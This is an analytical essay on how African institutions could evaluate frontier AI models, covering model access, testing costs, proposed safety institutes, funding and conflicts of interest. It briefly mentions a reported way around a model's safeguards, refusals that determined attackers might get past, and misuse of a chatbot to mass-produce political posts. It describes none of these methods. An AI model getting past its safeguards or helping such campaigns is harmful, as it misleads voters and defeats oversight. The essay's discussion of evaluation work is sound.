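Developers have good reasons to be careful about outside testing. A helpful-only model may explain how to make a weapon, so a leak could be dangerous, and early results could reveal trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure. These reasons are much weaker for the version a company is about to release to millions of people. A tester in Nairobi could check that version's refusals in Swahili a week before launch through an ordinary online interface. She would not have access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a confidentiality agreement could protect the launch date.

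Sienka Dounia, one of Ireri's co-authors, told Brookings that he had met with scepticism when he asked for access to models. One researcher's experience can't show how often this happens. Brookings suggests that African evaluators could overcome such scepticism by developing expertise that developers need, such as testing in several African languages, and offering it in exchange for access. Kenya already provided such expertise in the joint exercises but is not known to have received pre-release access in return, so evaluators may need to negotiate firmer terms for access when they offer their expertise.

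Evaluators elsewhere are left out too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders in general lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. It also finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

### How testers can lose access

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had acted because they learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall.

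Two weeks later, the government let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the suspension for everyone else on 1 July. The original order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a Kenyan evaluator who had moved to California to work at the company would have lost access along with her former colleagues in Nairobi.

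Britain also had trouble getting access to frontier models, although its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests them. In September 2026 the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Reports differed on who was responsible. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, while Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models until American officials judged them secure.

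In October Britain announced that its testers would, after all, get the models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III had helped. Narayan still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An African institute with less money and fewer connections in Washington should expect its access to be at least as fragile.

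Unpublished rules are another obstacle. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments therefore couldn't check whether the framework allowed foreign testers.

In the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, Yasmine Abdillahi argues that African governments should negotiate access together, because each has little leverage alone. Building the continent's own AI capacity could take five to ten years, while companies and governments are deciding who gets access now. A bloc could offer developers a much larger market than Kenya or Rwanda can. It would still have limited influence over Washington, since the June order also cut off America's allies.

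Even public models aren't available everywhere. Until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use Claude or its API. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, points out that Anthropic explained neither the exclusion nor its end. Some people got access by disguising their location, but Mbaya reads the terms as forbidding this and allowing the company to close their accounts. An evaluator who worked that way could lose access halfway through a test and might hesitate to publish her methods.

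### What testers can learn without an agreement

A public interface is enough for many of the tests most relevant to African users. Evaluators can measure refusals in Yoruba, check medical advice against local cases or see how an agent handles mobile money fraud. They test the version people use, with its safeguards in place, which is better for these purposes than a special version.

The same safeguards hide what the model could do without them. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so an outsider who asks for one learns little about the model's hacking ability, even though a determined attacker might later get past the refusal. Public testing also starts only at launch, after the developer has decided what to release.

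Outside evaluators can't see how other people use a model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that someone in Kenya had used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look spontaneous, ahead of the 2027 election. It found no sign of government involvement and said the posts hadn't reached genuine users, according to iAfrica. An evaluator could have tested whether Claude would write such posts, but only Anthropic could discover that someone was already using it to write them.

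Some of these limits don't apply to models with downloadable weights. Evaluators can train away the safeguards, keep the same version for years and test without sending patients' records abroad. They also don't need the developer's cooperation. In its list of evaluation reports, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks METR's 2025 tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement", while METR tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers.

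Brookings uses "open access" more broadly, for everything from downloadable weights to paid online interfaces, and considers it only a partial remedy. Developers choose what to share and can change their minds. Brookings also warns of an American rule that would have restricted exports of advanced models' weights, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect, but the order of June 2026 showed that the government could impose a broader restriction without that rule. Downloaded weights are much harder to take back. But the strongest models do not have open weights, so a tester who relies on open-weight models may learn little about the most dangerous abilities.

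### What testing costs

Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million output tokens could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million tokens, but 50 million tokens at that price cost $500. The paper's footnote links to a model price comparison website and doesn't explain the difference. Twelve months at $500 is $6,000, so the figure may be a yearly cost mislabelled as a monthly one.

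How far $500 goes depends on the test. These examples use the same early-2026 price and assumed lengths:

| Test | Output tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| The 4,216 GSMA and Zindi prompts, 500 tokens per answer | 2.1 million | $21 |
| The same prompts, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer | 23.2 million | $232 |
| 158 agent tasks, tried three times, 200,000 tokens each time | 94.8 million | $948 |

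Text sent to the model costs extra, and agents reread a lot of it. A model priced at $50 per million output tokens would raise the last figure to $4,740. Costs will probably grow as evaluators test more agents. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Still, a small team could afford one round of any of these tests.

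Paying people to grade a model's answers costs more than paying for the tokens to generate them. Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 clinic cases and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. The answers would cost $30. A clinician who spent ten minutes grading each one would need 500 hours, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Having a second clinician check every grade would double the grading cost. Free access to the model would therefore save this project very little.

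Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware for large open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. A computer for a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, costs about $4,500 to $9,000. At the token price they give, $40,000 would pay for four billion output tokens, enough for 50 million a month for almost seven years. Evaluators with that workload would need a better reason to buy the machines than avoiding recurring fees, a benefit the paper cites. For example, they might need to keep medical records in the country or continue working if a foreign company cut them off.

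Few people on the continent have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi's platform, cited by Brookings, 1% had GPUs on their premises and another 4% paid for them online. The rest used ordinary laptops or free services with restrictive limits. Most of those who paid could afford only about $1,000 a month, which Brookings equates to two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100. That is nearly $17 an hour, so the estimate may refer to a server with several of these processors.

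Brookings also reports that an A100 GPU costs 75% of annual output per person in Kenya. That would be less than $2,000, far below the usual price of an A100, so the real share is probably higher. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, and a team running long tests on its own machines would also have to pay for backup power. A team that tests models through an online interface, however, can work on a laptop.

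### Two ways to save money

Storing a large model's parameters less precisely lets it run on cheaper machines. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which need 671 gigabytes of memory at eight bits each, about 336 at four bits and about 168 at two. Evaluators would therefore need at least nine, five or three 80-gigabyte A100s respectively, plus room for the model's working memory. Ireri and colleagues hope that lower precision will bring leading open models within reach of consumer hardware. It does so for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits, but DeepSeek-V3 is too big for a consumer graphics card even at two bits.

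But rounding the parameters changes the model. It may fail to recognize a rare Hausa word or refuse a request that the full version would answer. A dangerous answer from the rounded model is therefore worth investigating, while a safe answer is only weak evidence that the full version would also answer safely. The evaluators could rent better machines for a few hours and repeat some of the tests at full precision, including some that the rounded model passed.

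Evaluators can also save money with a tiered pipeline, in which a cheap judge model grades the easy answers and passes the hard ones to an expensive judge. Suppose the cheap judge costs a tenth as much per answer and passes on 10% of the answers. Grading then costs 20% of what it would if the expensive judge graded everything. But if the cheap judge wrongly clears one harmful answer in five, the pipeline misses at least a fifth of the harmful answers. In languages where automatic judges are unreliable, evaluators should have native speakers check a random sample of the cleared answers, which uses up part of the saving.

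### Who pays?

African AI funding goes mainly to health, farming and education projects, according to Brookings. The essay advises safety researchers to apply for that money by showing how unsafe models could damage those projects. This can work, since the Gates Foundation paid for the trial of Penda's clinical tool. The approach suits tests of medical advice much better than tests for rare disasters, which a development funder may consider remote.

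Ireri and colleagues suggest that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon provide free computing, or that evaluators rent processors together. But computing is the smallest part of a budget like the one for the clinic cases, so funding salaries for graders and engineers would help more. Credits from a developer also leave the evaluator dependent on the company whose model she is testing. When Anthropic announced the Australian agreement, it also promised AUD$3 million in partnerships with research institutions there, for work on medicine and computer science education. Kenya's declaration included no money, and African safety groups don't appear to publish budgets detailed enough to show what they spend on evaluation.

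### People and local data

There appears to be no public count of trained safety evaluators in Africa or of those who have emigrated. The group seems small. Kenya probably sent the same four people to both joint exercises, and Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, writes that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Some training is available through programs such as ILINA, where Dounia was a fellow before becoming a research associate.

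The number of possible recruits is growing. Brookings cites rises of more than 45% in the number of open-source developers in countries such as Rwanda and Nigeria between 2022 and 2023. But a programmer still has to learn how to design a test and judge its results, and most company training doesn't teach this. iAfrica reports that Google ran workshops on its Gemini model in Nairobi in September 2026 and extended free subscriptions across 27 African countries. These programmes create more users, and so more need for evaluators, but they don't train people to test a model.

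Brookings argues that travel costs and strict visa requirements also keep African researchers out of international safety networks, though it gives no visa refusal rates. Evaluators can do much of their work online, but they can't join classified tests remotely, and it is harder to build trust with a developer's staff without meeting them.

Local data take the longest to obtain. Ireri and colleagues warn that records on health, infrastructure or government may be sparse or missing, so evaluators have to collect and check their own while the models keep changing. They suggest using a frontier model to generate cases that fill some of the gaps. This is cheap, but the model may leave out details missing from its training data, such as a clinic's own abbreviations. Kenyan and Rwandan health workers have shown they can write thousands of realistic questions, so paying people to do this would ease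 part of the shortage.

Where real records exist, sending patients' notes to a foreign developer for a test may compromise the patients' privacy, even if the researchers remove the names. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offered its pre-release testers the option to have none of their data kept, where technically feasible. A health ministry could ask for the same terms.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

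More testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

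The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company described a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

The true response rate is probably higher than 14%. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it or naming the people who found it, or it may already have been working on a fix. Testers with pre-release access often share their findings privately, and NIST reports that CAISI's agreements support voluntary product improvements. But when nobody describes a fix, the public has little way to know whether it happened.

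The figures can't show whether early access makes a company more likely to act. That would require comparing similar findings from testers with and without early access. Access would still help evaluators find more problems, and a company can fix a flaw more easily before launch. But if the public record is representative, an African institute that gained access and reported 100 serious risks might get a documented response to about 14 of them, or fewer if the institute is little known.

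Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for giving evaluators access, for companies to respond and make repairs, and for checking those repairs. A modest version of these procedures could go into any agreement that gives African evaluators access to a model. The developer would reply to their findings in writing by a set date, and the evaluators could retest the repaired model and publish the result.

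Who reports a finding can matter as much as the finding itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amazon's researchers had found weaknesses in Fable 5, and that Amazon was in contact with US officials about them, before the government restricted the model in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive took part in those exchanges. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but still had to suspend the model. An African evaluator with an equally good finding would need a similarly influential backer to have the same effect.

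## Which African institutions can evaluate frontier models, and which are proposed?

As of December 2026, no African institution appears to have both a legal mandate to test frontier models and the staff, money and model access to do it regularly. Kenya comes closest because its evaluators worked on two international tests, but the "Kenya AISI" credited in the test reports doesn't yet exist as an institute. A government institute could give an African evaluator's findings more weight with developers. Researchers in Nairobi and Cape Town can design tests, and Eswatini has opened a standards centre that has no laboratory yet. Most of the larger plans have no published budget.

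### A survey of 41 countries

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun and colleagues, reports that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 19 areas in 138 countries. To count, a country needed only one of three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions or the work of non-state groups. Africa's average score for safety, accuracy and reliability was the lowest of any region.

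The 26.8% figure is weak evidence of how many African states can test a model, because a few sentences in a policy could count as activity. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence, and part of that evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan calling for a future national plan to ensure that AI systems are safe. The share of states that could run a test was probably far below 26.8%. The index also left out 13 of Africa's 54 countries. If none of those had any activity, the share of countries with activity would fall to 20%.

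The data are also old. Researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, before Kenya joined the international network and before South Africa published a draft AI framework with a section on safety. When Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025, several African countries had teams that respond to cyberattacks, but none hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office.

### What is "Kenya AISI"?

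Mabonga reported that Kenya joined the network through its technology envoy, Philip Thigo. The report on the third joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), credits both safety institutes and government-mandated offices. The report on the second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), refers only to "representatives from" Kenya and the other members.

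In July 2026 UK AISI still described the network as "Institutes" in ten places, including Kenya. Two months later iAfrica reported that Kenya's safety institute did not exist yet. There appears to be no public record of a law, staff list or budget for a "Kenya AISI", so the name is best read as a label for Kenya's delegation.

Some of the delegation's skill may come from outside government. Stephanie Kasaon, whom Segun and colleagues list at AI Action Lab, contributed to the third exercise. The contributor list doesn't give affiliations, so she may not have worked on the tests for AI Action Lab. A team of outside experts may break up when the envoy changes jobs or the experts find other projects.

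Adan and colleagues class Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration" and found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the tests. A permanent institute with its own engineers would also be in a stronger position to demand better terms, including that right, and to repeat the tests itself.

### Kenya's planned institute

The Kenyan government's draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes an independent institute that would test models, attack them to find weaknesses, build benchmarks and track incidents. The Star (2026) reports that it would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they come into wide use. The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments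 on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the public until 4 August to respond to the draft.

The draft would also apply to foreign companies whose AI systems people use in Kenya, and it names model providers. That could give the institute more leverage than any existing African evaluator. It might, for example, require a supplier to hand over its test results before a Kenyan hospital could use its model. It would have much less power over a chatbot that Kenyans already use on their phones. The reported checks don't include weapons, large cyberattacks or the other severe risks that frontier evaluators usually test for, though the institute's remit is broad enough to cover them.

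The institute has no legal basis yet. The draft policy is a statement of intent, and it commits the government to a later Act that would establish a national AI council and define its powers. In August 2026 CIPESA, a technology policy organisation working in East and Southern Africa, pointed out that the draft ignored an AI Bill already before the Senate (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). The Bill would create a different overseer, an AI commissioner.

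Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that a Senate committee had recommended dropping the Bill and waiting for the national policy. Dropping the Bill could help the planned institute by removing a possible rival. It could also mean a long wait, because the government has to finish the policy and then get an Act through Parliament. The drafting committee had aimed to finish the policy by June 2026.

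Funding is also uncertain. Kenya's national AI strategy needs about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it. One per cent of that is about $2.4 million a year. Testing public models costs so little that this would pay for a useful small team, so Kenya could probably afford an institute if the government chose to fund one.

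The independence of the AI council and the safety institute will depend on details that the government hasn't settled. CIPESA doubts that the proposed council would be independent enough and wants it to have explicit powers to audit, demand information and report directly to Parliament. The safety institute would need similar protection because the government is also courting AI companies and investment, and officials might prefer not to publish a damaging result about a company about to open an office in Nairobi. CIPESA also warns that many Kenyan institutions lack resources and need to invest in keeping skilled staff. A trained evaluator could easily earn more at a foreign company.

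### Research groups in Nairobi and Cape Town

The ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, helped develop the most detailed method for designing severe-risk tests for African settings. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues set out the method but ran no tests. Wiaterek and colleagues list ILINA, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute as existing hubs that a regional safety body could build on. Abungu co-wrote both papers, so their list is not an independent assessment of ILINA. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, mainly trains people for the field, which could ease the shortage of evaluators.

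The University of Cape Town opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The Hub plans to do research, train people and influence policy over three years. Its partners include Masakhane, the African-language research community (ITWeb, 2025, *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates*).

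The Hub's research programme only partly overlaps with frontier evaluation. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists studies of AI-related violence against women, small tools for detecting disinformation in African languages, and methods for attacking "African-trained AI systems" to find their weaknesses. The systems it lists are local models rather than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Jonathan Shock, the interim director of the university's AI initiative, told IT-Online that existential risks are important, but that much of the world's safety work has focused on them. He wants more attention for problems the field has neglected in Africa.

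The Hub could still become useful for testing frontier models. Researchers can run a set of isiXhosa attacks on any model that accepts text, so they could try it on a local model and then on a frontier model through a public interface. The Hub is also expanding access to the processors that run large models, which would let researchers test large models with downloadable weights. It would need different experts to test whether models can help with pathogens or power-grid attacks, and the earlier argument about universal dangers suggests that those tests may not be the best use of its money.

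### New national bodies in Eswatini and Namibia

Eswatini, a country of just over a million people next to South Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The partners are the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, which provides technical and governance expertise. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the partners plan a laboratory to assess AI systems against international standards while accounting for African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions.

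The laboratory is still a proposal. The centre will first work on the standards authority's own operations, including an AI platform called EswasaOne that will help staff handle standards, certification and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators will come later. The partners may eventually certify AI systems, but they will need validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation to do so.

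The centre's chosen standards wouldn't be enough for a frontier evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. A company could have excellent procedures and still release a model that gives dangerous advice in siSwati, the national language. An auditor who checks only the procedures won't find that advice, so the centre's value for safety testing depends mostly on whether it builds the laboratory.

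The centre also has two possible conflicts of interest. AICE Africa is helping to build EswasaOne, so somebody else should assess that platform. According to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre also aims to help businesses adopt AI and to strengthen consumer protection. If it advises a company on adopting a system and then certifies that system, it will be judging its own advice. Separate teams for advice and certification would reduce this problem, but they may be hard to staff in a small country.

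Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026 with four centres, for datasets, research, software and innovation, but none of them tests models for safety. According to iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, each centre addresses a weakness found in the country's own 2025 assessment, such as the lack of training data in Namibian languages. The government has published no budget or staff numbers. The dataset centre could help evaluators elsewhere, because testing whether a model is safe in Oshiwambo requires prompts written by people who speak it.

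### Four plans for a shared body

Most of the larger proposals would pool the work of several countries. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study risks on the continent and work out policies to reduce them. It would also seek enough computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models. They don't say where it would be, who would govern it or what it would cost.

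The proposal pairs the institute with an annual African Union forum, which would have a mandate of at least ten years and whose jobs would include negotiating with technology companies on behalf of all member states. This negotiating role may matter more for access than the institute itself, because a developer can ignore a small laboratory's request more easily than one from an entire continent. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy already calls for a yearly conference on AI safety and for technical standards, but it relies on member states to carry them out.

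Orembo also wants a regional institute that works through the African Union. She thinks a sophisticated testing body in each of 54 countries is unlikely to be feasible because the countries differ so much in skills, infrastructure and regulation. She would give civil society groups an important role because they often hear about harm long before it appears in official reports. Her institute would therefore probably spend more time on failures in public services than on weapons or hacking.

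In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a quicker start, in which the Africa AI Council would first gather existing experts into a temporary working group to agree on a regional position and represent Africa in international meetings. A permanent task force would then ensure that models in use meet its safety standards. They prefer this to waiting for each country to build its own AI governance, because recommended timelines for doing so run from 12 months to more than 24.

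The choice of host could cause problems, because a task force that found a serious fault in a popular model would have to report it to a council whose main aim is to spread AI. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, started the Council to help build an AI economy, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expected it to avoid heavy regulation. They want the initial working group to be independent enough to work with others, but they don't specify how much autonomy the task force would have.

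The paper also overstates its case when it describes Africa as excluded from the international network, since Kenya had been a member for six months by then. But the continent as a whole had no representative there, and nothing obliged Kenya to share what it learned with its neighbours.

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa also proposed a BRICS mechanism for independent scientific evaluation in September 2026. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. Chinese companies make the best models with downloadable weights, so the group might be able to arrange tests of these models before release. After release, anyone with suitable machines can test them without permission. The mechanism would not improve access to American models. An evaluator that answers partly to the Chinese government would also have trouble convincing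 others that its verdict on a Chinese model was independent, just as American institutes do with American models.

The table compares the plans with Kenya's proposed institute and its recent agreement with Anthropic. It leaves out the BRICS idea.

| Plan | Mandate | Cost | Access to models | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya AI Safety Institute, draft policy | Test high-risk systems before wide use in Kenya | No dedicated money in the 2026/27 budget | Policy would cover foreign providers, but testing rights still need a law | Independent on paper |
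| African institute, Segun and colleagues | Test local models, study risks, evaluate frontier models | No figure | Seeks computing power; a separate forum would negotiate with companies | Left open |
| African Union institute, Orembo | Produce safety evidence from African settings | No figure | No specific route | Tied to the African Union, with a role for civil society |
| Task force, Wiaterek and colleagues | Check models in use, advise governments | No figure | Hopes to learn about risks through international forums | Autonomy left open |
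| Kenya and Anthropic declaration | Skills, research, public services, safety and evaluation | No funding announced | No specific access announced | Depends on cooperation with the company |

None of these plans guarantees access to models before their release. Even an institute with good facilities, a large staff and government support could have to wait until a model is public to evaluate it.

### One institute or many?

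Pooling staff in a regional institute would save scarce engineers. A hypothetical institute with 15 engineers and two graders for each of 25 languages, the minimum number of languages that Segun and colleagues want benchmarks to cover, would need 65 people. Separate institutes in all 54 African countries, with only ten staff each, would need 540, and most of the teams would have to write the same software.

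But 65 people couldn't study how nurses use a model in clinics across 54 countries. Contextual tests like this need local people who know the hospitals, can get ministry permission and will return when the supplier changes the model. Countries could sensibly share the computers, testing software and negotiations with developers, and leave contextual tests to national teams in universities, hospitals or regulators. Penda's trials in Nairobi show that a national team doesn't have to belong to a safety institute.

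A shared institute would also be slow to create if every member state had to agree on its host, leader and budget. Wiaterek and colleagues propose starting with a small expert group, which would partly avoid this problem. A few willing countries could go further and agree to accept each other's tests, and others could join later. If Kenya had tested a model in Swahili, Tanzania would need to check only what differed locally, such as treatment guidelines.

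A body that answers to governments is poorly suited to evaluating some risks. Segun and colleagues report activists' fears that Zimbabwe's facial recognition cameras could be used for surveillance, and similar worries about the police in Uganda. An African Union institute might be reluctant to test whether a model helps officials track their critics, because those officials' governments would be among its members. Universities and civil society groups are better suited to that work if they can publish safely. This is a good reason to keep several independent evaluators even if the region gets an institute.

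### What Kenya and Anthropic agreed

These plans still need laws and money, but Kenya has made an agreement directly with the developer Anthropic. Korir Sing'Oei, the top civil servant in the foreign ministry, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, signed the declaration on 22 September 2026 during the United Nations General Assembly in New York. It covers cooperation on safety and evaluation, as well as future pilot projects, training programmes and research with Kenyan institutions, iAfrica reports, but it includes no funding, computing time or timetable.

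The agreement took months to negotiate. Thigo opened talks in June and later met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 3 September, Anthropic's delegation and John Tanui of the ICT ministry discussed cybersecurity, training for civil servants and possible pilots. These talks suggest that the parties were serious about working together, but they don't show how much of that work will be testing.

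No Kenyan institution is clearly responsible for the evaluation part. The foreign ministry signed the declaration, the ICT ministry is responsible for the draft policy, and the institute that would normally run the tests doesn't exist. iAfrica considers it reasonable to work directly with Anthropic in the meantime, and it may be if Kenya uses the time to train evaluators who later join a public institute. If Anthropic mostly trains officials to use Claude, Kenya could become more dependent on the model without being any better able to test it.

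A useful follow-up agreement would name the Kenyan team, the models it may test and the date access starts. It would let the team choose its own tests and publish the results after giving Anthropic time to fix anything dangerous. Anthropic could reasonably ask for confidentiality before a launch. Without such terms, an evaluator in Nairobi gets no more access from the declaration than she already had through the public version of Claude.

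Thigo said in September that Kenya was also working on a declaration about AI safety with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The talks particularly emphasized protecting children. Australia and the United Kingdom both have institutes that work with Anthropic, so they could teach Kenyan evaluators a great deal, even if they couldn't share the company's confidential information.

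### Dependence on foreign governments

Britain is involved in nearly all of these efforts. Its foreign ministry co-funds the Cape Town Hub with Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. It also funds the process that produced Kenya's draft policy, as iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy* reports. It coordinates the international network that Kenya belongs to.

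The Hub's donors also support other groups. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* describes a new AI institute in Nairobi that builds on money from the same British and Canadian programme, with Sweden as a third donor. Segun and colleagues, who call for new institutions, include staff from both of the Hub's lead organisations and one author from the Canadian funder. Their recommendations may be right, but some of these researchers work for organisations that could benefit from a larger safety field in Africa.

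Donors can shape evaluators' work through the topics they fund. An evaluator who wants to study mobile money fraud may write a proposal about disinformation if the donor is funding that topic this year. There is no sign, however, that Britain or Canada has dictated any findings. A British adviser said his government's role in Kenya was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* reports that at the launch, the British official Emily Middleton hoped the Hub would become a "centre of gravity for African-led research".

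A lack of continuity is probably the greater danger. The Hub's plan runs for three years, until about September 2028. Training evaluators, building a set of tests and earning a developer's trust can take much of that time, and staff may leave if they don't know whether their contracts will be renewed. Having several funders would make the work less fragile, but only if they didn't all depend on the same British or Canadian programme. Even a small, permanent grant from an African government could keep a few engineers employed between foreign projects.

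### When the company under test pays

Money from developers creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the company has a stake in the result. An institute that gets half its budget from OpenAI might choose milder tests, delay a bad result until after a launch, or describe a serious failure in gentle language, all without falsifying anything. Readers can't easily detect this kind of bias, so even an honest result would be less convincing.

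Paying salaries is a bigger problem than getting free access to models, because an institute that lost its free credits could replace them fairly cheaply.

If developers are to pay for testing, someone else should control the money. A government could charge every AI supplier that sells to public services a fixed fee, and an independent board could pay testers from a common fund, so that no company could reward or punish them for their results. Kenya could include such a fee in the Act planned under its draft policy. The same arrangement could work for the independent audits that the policy would require of high-risk systems, and for Eswatini's certificates if the centre starts issuing them.

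An institute that refused a company's money would still have some conflict of interest, because the company would control access to its unreleased models. If the institute published harsh results, it might not get the next model early. Developers could reduce this pressure by promising several years of access, with a short list of reasons for ending it. An African institute could also keep part of its work on public and downloadable models, so it would still have something to test if a developer stopped cooperating.
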